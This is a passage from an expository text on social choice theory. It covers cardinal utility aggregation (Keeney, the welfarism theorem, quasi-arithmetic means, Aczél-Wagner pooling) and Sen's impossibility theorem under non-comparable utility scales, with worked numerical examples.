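The decision analyst Ralph Keeney (1975), in *A Group Preference Axiomatization with Cardinal Utility*, rewrote Arrow's list for von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities. His conditions are:

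1. There are at least two people and two alternatives, and the group has utilities for every combination of individual utilities.
2. If the group prefers x to y, it still does after some people's utilities for x rise and nothing else changes.
3. Removing an alternative leaves the group's utilities for the others the same, up to a positive affine transformation.
4. For any x and y, there is some combination of individual utilities for which the group prefers x to y.
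5. There is nobody whose preference for one alternative over another always becomes the group's.

The second and fourth conditions correspond to two on Arrow's 1951 list, which he later replaced with weak Pareto.

Keeney assumes that the group's utility for an alternative is a function u(u₁, …, u_N) of its members' utilities, and that the group uses the same function for every alternative. He proves that u meets the five conditions if and only if it never falls when someone's utility rises and it rises with the utilities of at least two people. In terms of derivatives, ∂u/∂uᵢ must be at least zero for everyone and positive for at least two people.

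A negative derivative would mean that x could fall in the group's ranking because somebody came to like it more, which violates the second condition. If all the derivatives were zero, the group could never prefer one option to another, which violates the fourth. If only one person's derivative were positive, that person would be a dictator. Conversely, if at least two people have positive derivatives, anyone can be overruled on a weak enough preference, so nobody is a dictator.

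The mean qualifies under Keeney's theorem because its derivative with respect to each person's utility is 1/N. Weighted averages with at least two positive weights also qualify, as does the sum of the utilities' square roots when all utilities are positive. The theorem therefore accepts many rules and gives no reason to prefer the mean. Keeney derives the weighted sum only in a second theorem, which covers alternatives with uncertain outcomes.

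Keeney's result does contrast with Arrow's, but much of the contrast comes from Keeney's starting assumption. A function that takes in one column at a time already meets the column-by-column version of independence. As long as the utilities and the function do not change, removing an alternative cannot affect how the rest are evaluated, so the third condition excludes no rule of this form.

The third condition matters when people's scales depend on which alternatives are available. In an earlier version with the same title, Keeney (1974) considers removing an alternative to which someone gave 0 or 1. In Profile 2, B leads A by 1.9 to 1.1. If C drops out and the group rescales each row to run from 0 to 1 again, then adds with equal weights, A leads B by 2 to 1.

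Keeney's remedy for a weighted sum is to keep the original scales and weights. A group that insists on new scales can get the same result by adjusting the weights. Before the stretching, persons 1 and 3 each had a gap of only 0.1 between A and B, so each now needs a tenth of person 2's weight. A then gets 0.2 and B gets 1, which restores B's lead of 0.8.

### The comparison that the weights require

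Keeney says the weights could be set by an outsider, whom he calls a benevolent dictator, or by the group itself. The outsider is not a dictator in Arrow's sense, because the outsider's role is to choose the rule. Each person states their own utilities on a scale from 0 to 1. Whoever sets the weights then has to compare changes in different people's utilities.

The outsider first considers everyone at 0 and asks whose move from 0 to 1 would be the greatest improvement. Suppose the answer is person 2. The outsider then asks how far person 2 would have to rise from 0 for the improvement to be as good as moving person 1 from 0 to 1. If the answer is halfway, person 1 should have half of person 2's weight. If the answer is the same for person 3, the three weights are ¼, ½ and ¼, since they must add up to 1. These weights put B above A in Profile 1.

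With N people, this takes N − 1 comparisons. Keeney admits that they are difficult, because the outsider has to imagine what 0 and 1 mean to each person and then judge how much each change matters. If the group sets its own weights, all the members have to make these judgments and agree on them. Keeney accepts that they may not agree, in which case the group cannot use the model as intended.

Equal weights do not avoid the comparison. They amount to answering that a move from 0 to 1 matters equally for everyone.

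### From a table to one ordering of utility vectors

Keeney assumed that the group applies one function to every alternative, and Shabani built the same assumption into the evaluation function. A group that works column by column could instead use different functions for different alternatives. For example, it could double person 1's weight when it evaluates A, because A is a road past person 1's house, and weight everyone equally for B and C. The *welfarism theorem* gives conditions under which a group must treat all alternatives alike.

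Besides unrestricted domain and numerical independence, the theorem requires *Pareto indifference*, which means that if each person gives x the same number as y, the group must rank them equally. With at least three alternatives, a social welfare functional meets these three conditions if and only if a single ordering of utility vectors determines the group's ranking for every table. Hammond (1996), in *Roberts' Weak Welfarism Theorem*, credits the result to d'Aspremont and Gevers and to Sen, who published it in 1977.

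The proof is easiest to follow with four alternatives. Let u = (1, 0, 0.8) and v = (0.6, 1, 0), the columns of A and B in Profile 1, and add two alternatives, D and E.

| | A | B | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First table | u | v | anything | anything |
| Middle table | u | v | u | v |
| Last table | anything | anything | u | v |

Suppose that the group ranks A above B in the first table.

1. Unrestricted domain guarantees a ranking for the middle table. The columns for A and B are the same there, so by numerical independence A is still above B.
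2. In the middle table everyone gives D the same number as A, and E the same number as B. By Pareto indifference, D ties with A and E ties with B. Since the group ranking is transitive, D is above E.
3. The columns for D and E are the same in the last table, so by numerical independence D is above E there too.

So any alternative with column u ranks above any alternative with column v, whatever the alternatives are and whatever else is in the table. This ordering of vectors is transitive because any three vectors can be the columns of one table. With only three alternatives, the proof replaces the columns one at a time and takes more steps.

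If we use the mean, this single ordering puts u above v because u's mean is 1.8 and v's is 1.6. The theorem also allows weighted sums or ranking by the smallest number. It reduces choosing a rule for all possible tables to choosing one ordering of lists of numbers, but it doesn't determine which ordering to choose.

The corresponding condition for rankings was neutrality, which required the same verdict on a transfer from rich Peter to poor Paul as on one from poor Peter to rich Paul. This objection to neutrality does not apply when utilities are numerical, because the two transfers can then have different utility vectors. For example, the first might lower Peter from 0.9 to 0.85 and raise Paul from 0.2 to 0.4, while the second lowers Peter from 0.2 to 0.1 and raises Paul from 0.9 to 0.92. Adding the utilities favors the first transfer and opposes the second. This works only if the numbers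 are comparable between the two men.

### What the single ordering leaves out

Once utility vectors determine the ranking, no other fact about an alternative can affect it. Suppose a town can close its only newspaper or keep it open, and each person would be equally well off either way. The group must be indifferent between the two, even if closing the paper would violate someone's rights. Promises, desert and the fairness of the procedure likewise matter only through their effects on people's utilities.

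The usual version of the theorem holds facts other than utilities fixed, which makes it hard to see whether a rule ignores them. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2004), in *Multi-Profile Welfarism*, therefore let these facts vary along with the utilities. Their examples include freedom of the press, how long people live and whether they work hard. Their independence condition applies only if both the utilities and the other facts about x and y are the same in two situations, so on its own it lets the group take these facts into account. But combined with Pareto indifference and a domain that contains every combination of utilities and other facts, it implies that the group must ignore them.

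The large domain is essential. Blackorby and colleagues describe a rule for a domain with only two possible sets of non-utility facts. The rule adds up two people's utilities under one set and counts the worse-off person's utility three times under the other. It meets Pareto indifference, and it meets independence because no alternative has the same facts in both sets. But it doesn't use a single ordering of utility vectors. The full domain includes some unlikely combinations, such as an extreme disability with any level of well-being, and a critic may see no reason to require a rule to handle them.

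Most of the dispute is about Pareto indifference. Blackorby and colleagues defend it with the philosopher Robert Goodin's principle that one alternative can be better than another only if it is better for somebody. Without this principle, they argue, a group might make changes that benefit nobody and perhaps harm everyone. Sen objects that people may adapt to bad circumstances, so someone in a hopeless position "may have the courage to desire little". Blackorby and colleagues accept that the utility numbers must measure well-being broadly, including liberty and good relationships, and not just what people say they want. They concede that without such a measure their conditions would be much less appealing.

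I think this answers Sen's objection about adaptation but not the objection about rights. A person can have a right to something that would not improve their life, and a better measure of well-being won't register a violation of that right.

Giving up only Pareto indifference would do little to protect rights. In 1980 the economist Kevin Roberts proposed a version of the theorem that replaces it with weak Pareto, and Hammond corrected that version by strengthening a continuity condition. Under the corrected version, there is still a numerical function of utility vectors, and the group must prefer x to y whenever the function is higher for x. Other facts can matter only when the function gives x and y the same value. For instance, a group could rank options by mean utility and break ties in favor of a free press, but any difference in the means, however small, would override the preference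 for a free press.

Weak Pareto can conflict with rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Sen's 1970 proof that weak Pareto and unrestricted domain are incompatible with giving each person a private sphere in which their own preference decides. d'Aspremont and Gevers say that numerical independence makes social welfare functionals poorly suited to discussing rights, and they recommend models of games instead.

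They also note that the numbers need not measure utility. An observer could use life expectancy or the opportunities open to each person, and the theorem would still hold. The numbers can therefore reflect some of the excluded facts, but the observer must then decide how many points a lost opportunity is worth.

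## What singles out the mean among rules that return numbers

The sum of square roots satisfies Keeney's conditions, as does the mean, and the welfarism theorem does not determine how to order utility vectors. Both results concern how a group ranks its alternatives. An evaluation function returns numbers, and a group can require more of a number than of a position in a ranking. If three people each give A 0.25, the square roots add up to 1.5. This sum may be fine for ranking A against B, but it is a poor summary of what the three people think of A.

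### Five conditions on an average

Write M(u₁, …, u_N) for the group's number for one alternative. Marichal (2009), in *Aggregation functions for decision making*, catalogues conditions that such a rule might meet. Five of them matter here:

- *Unanimity*: if everyone gives the number u, the group's number is u.
- *Strict monotonicity*: if somebody's number rises and nobody's falls, the group's number rises.
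- *Symmetry*: the group's number stays the same if people swap numbers.
- *Continuity*: the group's number does not jump when people's numbers change gradually.
- *Decomposability*: if every member of a subgroup replaces his or her number with the subgroup's own average, the group's number stays the same.

Unanimity alone does not keep the result within the range of people's numbers. Marichal quotes an old example, which for three people is u₃ + (u₃ − u₁) + (u₃ − u₂). It returns the common number whenever people agree, but for A's column in Profile 1, (1, 0, 0.8), it returns 1.4, which is more than anyone gave. Adding monotonicity prevents this. Raising everyone to the highest number in the column cannot lower the result, and by unanimity the result would then equal that number, so the original result cannot be above it.

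Decomposability applies to rules defined for groups of every size. In A's column, persons 1 and 2 have a mean of 0.5. Replacing both their numbers gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.8), whose mean is still 0.6. A city could therefore work out its average from each district's average and number of residents. (For preferences the corresponding condition is much harder to meet, as Mori (2026), in *The Impossibility of a Gerrymander-Proof Representative Democracy*, proves.)

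The median fails this condition. The median of A's column is 0.8, but it drops to 0.5 if persons 1 and 2 first replace their numbers with 0.5.

Decomposability also excludes some rules that people might want on moral grounds. Suppose a rule for three people gives half the weight to the lowest number, a third to the middle one and a sixth to the highest, and for two people gives two thirds to the lower number and a third to the higher. A's column then gets 0.43. If persons 2 and 3 first replace their numbers with their average under this rule, 0.27, the column gets 0.39. The rule therefore violates decomposability, though it meets the other four conditions. Someone who thinks a person's claim depends on how many others are worse off has a reason to reject decomposability.

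### The Kolmogorov-Nagumo theorem

In 1930 the mathematicians Andrey Kolmogorov and Mitio Nagumo independently proved that a rule meets all five conditions if and only if it has the form

M(u₁, …, u_N) = g⁻¹( (g(u₁) + … + g(u_N)) / N ),

where g is a continuous function that always rises or always falls. These rules are the *quasi-arithmetic means*. The group converts each number with g, takes the ordinary mean, and converts the result back. Replacing g by rg + s, with r not zero, makes no difference to M.

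| g(u) | Average of 0.2 and 0.8 | Name |
|---|---|---|
| u | 0.50 | Arithmetic mean |
| log u | 0.40 | Geometric mean |
| 1/u | 0.32 | Harmonic mean |
| u² | 0.58 | Quadratic mean |

The arithmetic mean of two numbers is the same distance from both, while the geometric mean is the same ratio from both. For 0.2 and 0.8, the arithmetic mean is 0.5 and the geometric mean is 0.4, which is twice 0.2 and half of 0.8. The choice of mean can change the group's ranking. If one person gives x 0.2, another gives it 0.8, and both give y 0.45, x ranks higher by the arithmetic mean and y ranks higher by the geometric mean.

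In *N-ary quasi-arithmetic means and families without regularity*, Kiss and Shulman (2026) build g from the rule's own results. They start with groups in which everyone gives either a low number a or a high number b. Let h(p/q) be the rule's result when p out of q people give b. This result depends only on the proportion p/q. If the group doubles in size with the same proportion, it consists of two copies of the original. Decomposability lets us replace each person's number with the original group's result, and by unanimity the larger group then has that result too.

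Now suppose two people give h(¼) and h(¾). The first can stand in for four people, one giving b and three giving a, and the second for four people, three giving b and one giving a. By decomposability, the average of the two people's numbers equals the average of all eight. Four of the eight give b, so the result is h(½). The rule therefore averages the proportions ¼ and ¾ and then applies h. The same argument works for any number of people and any fractions, and g is the inverse of h. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.8, the arithmetic mean gives h(t) = 0.2 + 0.6t and the geometric mean gives h(t) = 0.2 × 4ᵗ.

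This covers only the values that h takes at fractions. The classical theorem covers the rest by assuming continuity. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) drops that assumption for rules whose result scales with people's numbers, so that doubling every number doubles the result. Kiss and Shulman show that strict monotonicity makes continuity unnecessary in general, because a gap in the values of h would produce uncountably many separate intervals on the number line, which is impossible.

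*Barycentrically associative and preassociative functions* (2014) points out that the unanimity assumption is also unnecessary. Suppose everyone gives u and the group's number is c. Decomposability, applied to the whole group as a subgroup, means that replacing everyone's u with c leaves the result at c. But strict monotonicity would make the result rise if c were higher than u, and fall if c were lower. So c equals u, and the theorem depends only on symmetry, strict monotonicity and decomposability.

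One further condition leaves only the arithmetic mean. Suppose everyone's numbers change to a new unit and a new zero, the same for all. The group's number should change in the same way:

M(ru₁ + s, …, ru_N + s) = rM(u₁, …, u_N) + s, for every r > 0 and every s.

One possible condition is that changing the zero or unit of everyone's scale should change the result in the same way. Adding 0.2 to both 0.2 and 0.8 raises their arithmetic mean by 0.2, from 0.5 to 0.7. Their geometric mean rises from 0.40 to 0.63 instead of 0.60, so it doesn't meet the condition. Marichal credits Nagumo with proving that, for positive numbers, the arithmetic mean is the only quasi-arithmetic mean that meets it. The condition is reasonable only if the zero is a convention and everyone uses the same scale.

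### Dividing a fixed total

A second argument for the arithmetic mean involves all the alternatives at once. Suppose each person divides a budget of 1 among A, B and C.

| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Person 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Geometric mean | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 |

The geometric means leave 0.4 of the budget unspent. Dividing them all by 0.6 brings the total back to 1 and gives A 0.67. But A's share then depends on the numbers in the other columns. If person 1 splits the remaining 0.2 equally between B and C, and person 2 does the same with the remaining 0.8, the geometric means are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2. After rescaling, A gets 0.5, although nobody has changed their number for A.

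The mathematicians János Aczél and Carl Wagner proved in 1980 that weighted arithmetic means are the only way to avoid this problem, and Wagner and the philosopher Keith Lehrer developed the result in a book the next year. Wagner (2014), in *Arithmetic Probability Pooling*, states it for people who divide a total of 1 among at least three alternatives. The rule must return a division of the same total for every combination of individual divisions, and it must meet two conditions:

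- *Separate treatment*: the rule works column by column, so the group's number for x is f_x(p₁(x), …, p_N(x)), where pᵢ(x) is the number that person i gives x.
- *Zero preservation*: if everyone gives x zero, the group gives x zero.

A rule meets these conditions if and only if there are nonnegative weights w₁, …, w_N that add up to 1, such that the group's number for every x is w₁p₁(x) + … + w_Np_N(x).

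The functions f_x may differ between alternatives, and the theorem does not require continuity or monotonicity. Fioravanti (2024) notes in *Fuzzy Classification Aggregation* that zero preservation is weaker than unanimity, because it applies only when people agree on zero. Adding symmetry makes the weights equal.

The central step of the proof compares two tables. Let X and Y be columns with one number per person, where each person's two numbers add up to at most 1. Everybody gives zero to any alternatives beyond the first three.

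| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First table | X | Y | 1 − X − Y |
| Second table | 0 | X + Y | 1 − X − Y |

1. The group's numbers add up to 1 in both tables. So f_A(X) + f_B(Y) + f_C(1 − X − Y) = 1, and, since zero preservation gives A nothing in the second table, f_B(X + Y) + f_C(1 − X − Y) = 1.
2. Column C is the same in both tables, so subtracting one equation from the other gives f_B(X + Y) = f_A(X) + f_B(Y).
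3. Setting Y to zero gives f_B(X) = f_A(X). The same argument works for any pair of alternatives, so the group uses one function f for all of them.
4. Therefore f(X + Y) = f(X) + f(Y), which is Cauchy's functional equation.

The rest of the proof solves this equation. Since f is additive, it is the sum of N functions, one for each person. Let φ(t) be the group's number for an alternative to which person i gives t and everyone else gives zero. Then φ(s + t) = φ(s) + φ(t), so φ(½) is half of φ(1), φ(⅓) is a third of it, and φ(t) = tφ(1) for every fraction t between 0 and 1. Since φ is never negative, it never falls as t rises. Any other t lies between fractions that are arbitrarily close to it, so φ(t) = tφ(1) holds there too. The weight wᵢ is φ(1). If everyone gives the whole total to A, the other alternatives get 0 by zero preservation, so A gets 1 and the weights add up to 1.

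The theorem fails when there are only two alternatives. Three people could then take the median of their numbers for each alternative, and the two medians would always sum to 1. For example, if the median for A is 0.7, the median for B is 0.3. With three alternatives, the medians can fail to sum to 1. If each person assigns 1 to a different alternative and 0 to the other two, each alternative receives one 1 and two 0s. All three medians are then 0, so the group spends nothing.

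Without zero preservation, some perverse rules become possible. With three alternatives, Wagner's example amounts to subtracting one person's number for each alternative from 1 and halving the result. If that person chooses (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the group gets (0.2, 0.35, 0.45), which reverses the person's order. In 1984 Aczél, Wagner and Che Tat Ng described all the rules that separate treatment allows when the number of alternatives is finite. Apart from weighted means, each rule mixes people's numbers with a fixed division that doesn't depend on them, and some of the weights may be negative.

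The theorem is a strong reason to average budgets if it is reasonable to treat each item separately. Dietrich and List (2017) defend this condition for probabilities in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one*, arguing that it is simple to apply and prevents whoever sets the agenda from changing the group's probability for one event by adding or removing others. They add that it has well-known problems.

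The case for averaging utilities is weaker, because utilities have no natural total. The rows of Profile 1 add up to 1.6, 1.3 and 1.8. A group could rescale each row to add up to 1, but then it would no longer be treating the alternatives separately.

### Why Arrow gets a dictator

Separate treatment plays the same role as ordinal independence in Arrow's theorem, and zero preservation, like weak Pareto, makes the group respect a unanimous opinion. Dietrich and List show that requirements of these two kinds lead to weighted averaging when people combine probabilities, and to dictatorship when they combine rankings or yes-or-no judgments. Their earlier paper, *The aggregation of propositional attitudes* (2010), covers both outcomes with a single theorem, though they later issued a correction to that paper.

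Weighted averaging differs from the rules in Arrow's theorem because it lets a coalition's power be divided. Suppose every member of a coalition gives A a 1 and everyone else gives A a 0. The group's number for A is then the sum of the members' weights. If the coalition splits in two, its weight is divided between the parts, and each keeps some influence. In Arrow's proof, when a decisive coalition splits in two, one part keeps all the power.

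The same happens with budgets if each person, and the group, must give the whole total to one alternative. The group's numbers can then only be 0 or 1, so the weights must also be 0 or 1. Since the weights add up to 1, one person has all the weight. If the group may divide the total, three people with equal weights and different favourites can give each favourite a third.

A similar contrast appears when people sort objects into categories. François Maniquet and Philippe Mongin proved in 2016 that if there are at least three categories and none may stay empty, every rule that respects unanimity and treats objects separately is a dictatorship. Fioravanti lets an object belong partly to one category and partly to another. With at least three objects, a weighted average that gives positive weight to two or more people then satisfies zero preservation, treats objects separately and has no dictator.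 If the group must also accept a category's total membership whenever everyone agrees on it, these averages are the only such rules.

### When only whole units are allowed

People don't use every number between 0 and 1. Suppose each person divides 100 points in whole numbers, and the group's division of 100 points must also use whole numbers. The two tables in the proof still work because sums and differences of whole numbers are whole numbers. So f(X + Y) = f(X) + f(Y) as before.

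If everyone gives A all 100 points, the group does too. By additivity, if everyone gives A one point, the group also gives A one point. That point is the sum of what the group gives A when only person 1 gives it a point, when only person 2 does, and so on for all N people. Each of these amounts is a whole number of at least zero, so one of them is 1 and the rest are 0. The person whose point produces the 1 is a dictator.

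Wagner (2009) gave an early version of this result in *Allocation Aggregation for a Finite Valuation Domain*. Bradley and Wagner discuss its significance in *Realistic Opinion Aggregation* (2012) and argue that real allocation problems always involve finitely many values. In *An impossibility theorem for allocation aggregation*, Wagner and Shattuck (2012) find that dropping zero preservation adds only the rules that return the same division whatever people say. Their theorem holds for any finite set of permitted values that contains 0, contains the total minus x whenever it contains x, and contains x + y whenever it contains x and y and their sum does not exceed the total.

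The result counts against averaging only when the group must use the same set of values as its members. A committee dividing money usually doesn't have this restriction, so if two people give A 33 and 34 points, it can report their mean, 33.5.

The restriction matters when the units cannot be divided, as when a firm assigns ten employees to three departments. The firm can still average people's proposals, round every mean down, and assign the remaining employees to the departments with the largest fractions. This violates separate treatment, since whether a department with a mean of 4⅔ gets 4 or 5 employees depends on the other departments' fractions. But every department ends up less than one employee from its mean.

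## Why the impossibility returns when each person's scale is arbitrary

The theorems that single out the mean take people's numbers as given. But the zero and unit of a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility scale are arbitrary, so a group that averages such utilities needs to know whether its result depends on which ones people used.

### Doubling one person's numbers

Suppose person 2 in Profile 1 reports (0, 2, 0.6) instead of (0, 1, 0.3).

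| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Person 2, doubled | 0 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Person 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum | 1.8 | 2.6 | 1.6 |

The sums were 1.8, 1.6 and 1.3 before, so B replaces A at the top. But person 2's preferences over lotteries haven't changed. Person 2 still ranks the alternatives B, C, A, and is still indifferent between C for certain and a lottery that yields B with probability 0.3 and A otherwise.

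Adding a constant to one person's numbers does not change the order of the sums. If person 2 adds 5 to every number, all three sums rise by 5. To use the mean, people's scales therefore need a common unit but not a common zero. A stays above B only as long as person 2's loss from having A instead of B, which is 1 in Profile 1, counts for less than the combined gain of 1.2 for persons 1 and 3.

### Conditions for scales that nobody can compare

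Social choice theorists express assumptions about scales as *invariance conditions*. A list of masses in kilograms contains the same information as the list in grams, and nobody should reach a different conclusion from the second list. In the same way, an invariance condition specifies which changes to people's numbers make no difference to the information in the table, and requires the group ranking to stay the same under those changes. Two such conditions assume that nothing connects one person's scale to another's:

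- *Ordinal non-comparability*: the group ranking stays the same if each person's numbers go through a strictly increasing function, possibly a different one for each person.
- *Cardinal non-comparability*: the group ranking stays the same if each person's uᵢ becomes aᵢuᵢ + bᵢ, where aᵢ is positive and both aᵢ and bᵢ may differ from person to person.

The ordinal condition is more demanding because it also covers changes that alter the relative size of the gaps, such as squaring positive numbers. The mean violates both conditions because both cover doubling person 2's numbers (a₂ = 2 in the second condition), which can change the mean's ranking. The mean does meet a weaker condition, in which aᵢ must be the same for everyone but bᵢ may differ. This formalizes a common unit without a common zero.

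Cardinal non-comparability seems to allow the use of much more information than Arrow's framework does, because changing the zero and unit of person 1's scale cannot turn their row in Profile 1, (1, 0.6, 0), into their row in Profile 2, (1, 0.9, 0).

### Sen's theorem

Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that the extra information is no help. With at least three alternatives, no social welfare functional meets unrestricted domain, social ordering, weak Pareto, numerical independence, non-dictatorship and cardinal non-comparability. "Cardinality alone seems to kill no dragons", Sen wrote, in a passage quoted by Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*

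The reason is that numerical independence lets the rule use only two numbers per person when it ranks two alternatives, and two numbers on an arbitrary scale convey nothing but their order. Suppose that somebody gives x the number p and y a lower number q in one table, and gives them r and a lower number s in another. Set

a = (r − s)/(p − q) and b = r − ap.

Then a is positive, ap + b = r and aq + b = s, so a change of scale turns p and q into r and s. If the person gives x and y equal numbers in both tables, adding a constant is enough.

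Profiles 1 and 2 show how this works. Everyone ranks A against B the same way in both, but the numbers differ. Rewrite Profile 1 by multiplying person 1's numbers by 0.25 and adding 0.75, and by dividing person 3's numbers by 8:

| Profile 1, rewritten | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| Person 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Person 3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.125 |

1. Each row is a rescaled row of Profile 1. By cardinal non-comparability, the group ranks A against B the same way in both tables.
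2. Columns A and B are the same here as in Profile 2. By numerical independence, the group ranks A against B the same way in these two tables as well.
3. The group therefore ranks A against B the same way in Profile 1 and Profile 2.

The same argument applies to any two alternatives and any two tables in which everybody ranks them the same way. Cardinal non-comparability and numerical independence therefore imply ordinal independence. If everyone's complete ranking is the same in two tables, the group ranks every pair the same way in both, so its complete ranking is the same too. The functional is then one of Arrow's social welfare functions, and by Arrow's theorem it has a dictator. *Social Welfare Functionals on Restricted Domains and in Economic Environments* (Bordes, Hammond and Le Breton, 2004) traces this argument to Theorem 8∗2 of Sen's book.

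The rows do contain information about strength of preference, such as where B falls between C and A for person 1. But that information depends on the numbers for all three alternatives, and under numerical independence the group can't use the numbers for C when it ranks A against B.

Weakening the other conditions does not help much. Bordes and colleagues replace weak Pareto with the requirement that the group's strict ranking of two alternatives not be fixed in advance. The group then treats all alternatives as equal, has a dictator, or has an *inverse dictator*, whose strict preferences it always reverses. Their result doesn't require every table to be possible, and they adapt it to economies in which people care only about the goods they consume themselves. The result doesn't cover dividing a single cake among people who each want as much as possible, because everyone's ranking of the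 divisions is then known from the start.

Baccelli points out that the proof needs both the zero and the unit of each person's scale to be arbitrary. Suppose the zero is fixed and only the unit is arbitrary, as with length. If all the numbers are positive, the group can rank alternatives by the product of the numbers, or equivalently by their geometric mean. Let two people give x the numbers 2 and 3 and y the numbers 1 and 5. The products are 6 and 5, so x wins, and it still wins if the second person's numbers are doubled, because both products double. If the first person's zero were also arbitrary, we could add 1 to that person's numbers. The products would then be 9 and 10, and y would win.

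Restricting utilities to positive numbers is a substantial assumption for welfare, because it excludes any alternative that leaves somebody below zero, though Baccelli regards it as innocuous. Kai-Yuen Tsui and John Weymark showed in 1997 that once negative numbers are allowed, every continuous rule that meets weak Pareto has a dictator. A rule is continuous if a strict ranking of two utility vectors survives sufficiently small changes in both.

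### A change of units or a change in welfare

Welfare numbers can change because people's lives have changed or because somebody has changed the units. Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, object that Sen's framework cannot distinguish the two. Suppose two people's welfare is their life expectancy, which is 40 and 70 years under x, and 50 years each under y. The group regards 25 years as the minimum acceptable. If both alternatives give everyone at least 25 years, the group chooses the one with more total years. Otherwise it chooses the one that is better for whoever is worst off.

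| | x | y | The group prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original lives, in years | (40, 70) | (50, 50) | x |
| Lives half as long, in years | (20, 35) | (25, 25) | y |
| Lives half as long, in half-years | (40, 70) | (50, 50) | y |

The first and third lines contain the same numbers but describe different lives, so the group has a sensible reason to treat them differently. A social welfare functional can't, because its only input is the numbers. Sen had noticed the problem by 1977. He wrote that the invariance conditions did not distinguish an increase in everyone's welfare from a change to a smaller unit of measurement, but he did not propose a remedy.

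The proof of Sen's theorem treats the two kinds of change as if they were the same. In the first step, person 1's 0.9 for B is only a new label for the 0.6 of Profile 1. In the second step, it counts as the same evaluation as the 0.9 of Profile 2, where person 1 may really like B better. Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, argue more generally that the two conditions are plausible only on incompatible readings of the numbers. Numerical independence makes sense if the same number always stands for the same level of welfare, but the invariance condition makes sense only if the same number can stand for different levels.

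Morreau and Weymark avoid the impossibility by giving the rule each person's scale along with the numbers. A scale consists of the permitted numbers and an interpretation of each one. Independence and Pareto indifference then apply only between tables that use the same scales. Invariance applies only when the numbers and the scales change together, so that the new numbers mean what the old ones did. The second step of the proof then fails because the rewritten table and Profile 2 use different scales.

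The group can now choose an ordering of utility vectors for one set of scales, and the invariance condition determines the ordering for every other set. For example, it could add up the numbers in Profile 1 as they stand. If person 2 then switches to a unit half the size, person 2's numbers double. The group halves them before adding, so A still ranks first.

But Morreau and Weymark's conditions would also allow the group to count person 2's numbers twice from the start, which would put B on top. Even if the group knows what each number means to the person who gives it, it still has to decide how much a step on one person's scale should count against a step on another's.

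### A yardstick for each person

Nebel (2023), in *Ethics without numbers*, goes further and removes the numbers. The rule takes people's welfare levels themselves as its input, whatever those are, so any change in the input is a real change in welfare. Nebel assumes that the differences between one person's welfare levels have ratios to one another, but that they can't be compared with anyone else's.

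Nebel shows that a rule much like averaging is still possible. The rule uses a fixed amount of welfare for each person as a yardstick. For person 2, this could be the amount of welfare that person loses from a mild headache today. To compare x with y, the rule divides each person's gain or loss by that person's yardstick and adds up the results. Using smaller units makes no difference, because it multiplies the gain and the yardstick by the same number. But if everything comes to matter twice as much to person 2, that person's gains and losses count double, because the yardstick stays at today's amount.

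Nebel also describes a non-dictatorial rule, based on work by Christian List, that uses only the order of each person's own levels. It selects one level for each person and prefers whichever alternative puts more people above their selected levels. Person 1 breaks ties, then person 2, and so on. Suppose the scales are the same in Profiles 1 and 2 and everyone's selected level is the one represented by 0.5. In Profile 1, A and B each put two people above their selected levels and C puts one. Person 1 breaks the tie, so the ranking is A, B, C. In Profile 2, B and C each put two people above their selected levels and A puts one. Person 1 again breaks the tie, so the ranking is B, C, A. Person 1 prefers A to B in both profiles, but the rule ranks B above A in Profile 2.

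Nebel argues by analogy that these rules don't compare people, even though they treat one person's yardstick or selected level like another's. We can say that one object's temperature is below the boiling point of water and another's mass is above that of the standard kilogram, without being committed to saying that the first object is cooler than the second is heavy.

The analogy shows that such rules are meaningful, which refutes the claim that only dictatorships are meaningful without comparable scales. It does not help anyone choose the yardsticks. If the yardsticks give the sums of Profile 1, halving person 2's yardstick doubles that person's influence and puts B above A. Changing all the yardsticks in the same proportion leaves the ranking unchanged, so only their relative sizes matter. Choosing those relative sizes requires the judgment that Keeney's outsider had to make to set the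 weights. Someone has to make that judgment, whether it is called a comparison of welfare or, as Nebel prefers, a claim about which outcomes are better.

Hedden and Nebel also mention three arguments for keeping the invariance condition even when it requires the group to ignore real changes in welfare. The first is that nobody could tell the situations in question apart, so nobody could know the correct ranking if it depended on the difference between them. The second is that they may not be different situations at all. The third is that rules that meet the condition are simpler. Hedden and Nebel reply that all three rest on claims far more contentious than the idea that a change from pounds to kilograms shouldn't matter.

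That is true, but the first argument is strong when the numbers come from people's choices between lotteries. If person 2 came to care twice as much about everything, person 2 would still make the same choices. A group whose only evidence is its members' choices could not detect the change, so it could not apply a rule that responds to it. Sen's theorem remains a serious obstacle for such a group, but it is less of one for an observer who also knows how people live and what they suffer.

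### Must a group compare its members?

In his 1951 book, Arrow presented the theorem as showing what follows if interpersonal comparisons are impossible. By the 1970s, it was common to say that a group must either compare its members' welfare or have a dictator. Baccelli distinguishes a narrow and a broad reading of the claim that such comparisons are necessary.

The narrow reading is false because an acceptable rule need not assume that people's scales are linked in a way that makes levels or differences of welfare comparable between people. A group can give points for places in each person's ranking, or rescale each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 before adding them. Both rules let everyone choose their own zero and unit, satisfy weak Pareto and have no dictator. Sen's theorem doesn't rule them out because they violate numerical independence.

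On the broad reading, an acceptable rule must compare something about people, though not necessarily their welfare. Both rules just mentioned do this. The points rule treats a step down person 1's ranking as equal to a step down person 2's, and the rescaling rule treats the distance from worst to best as equal for everyone.

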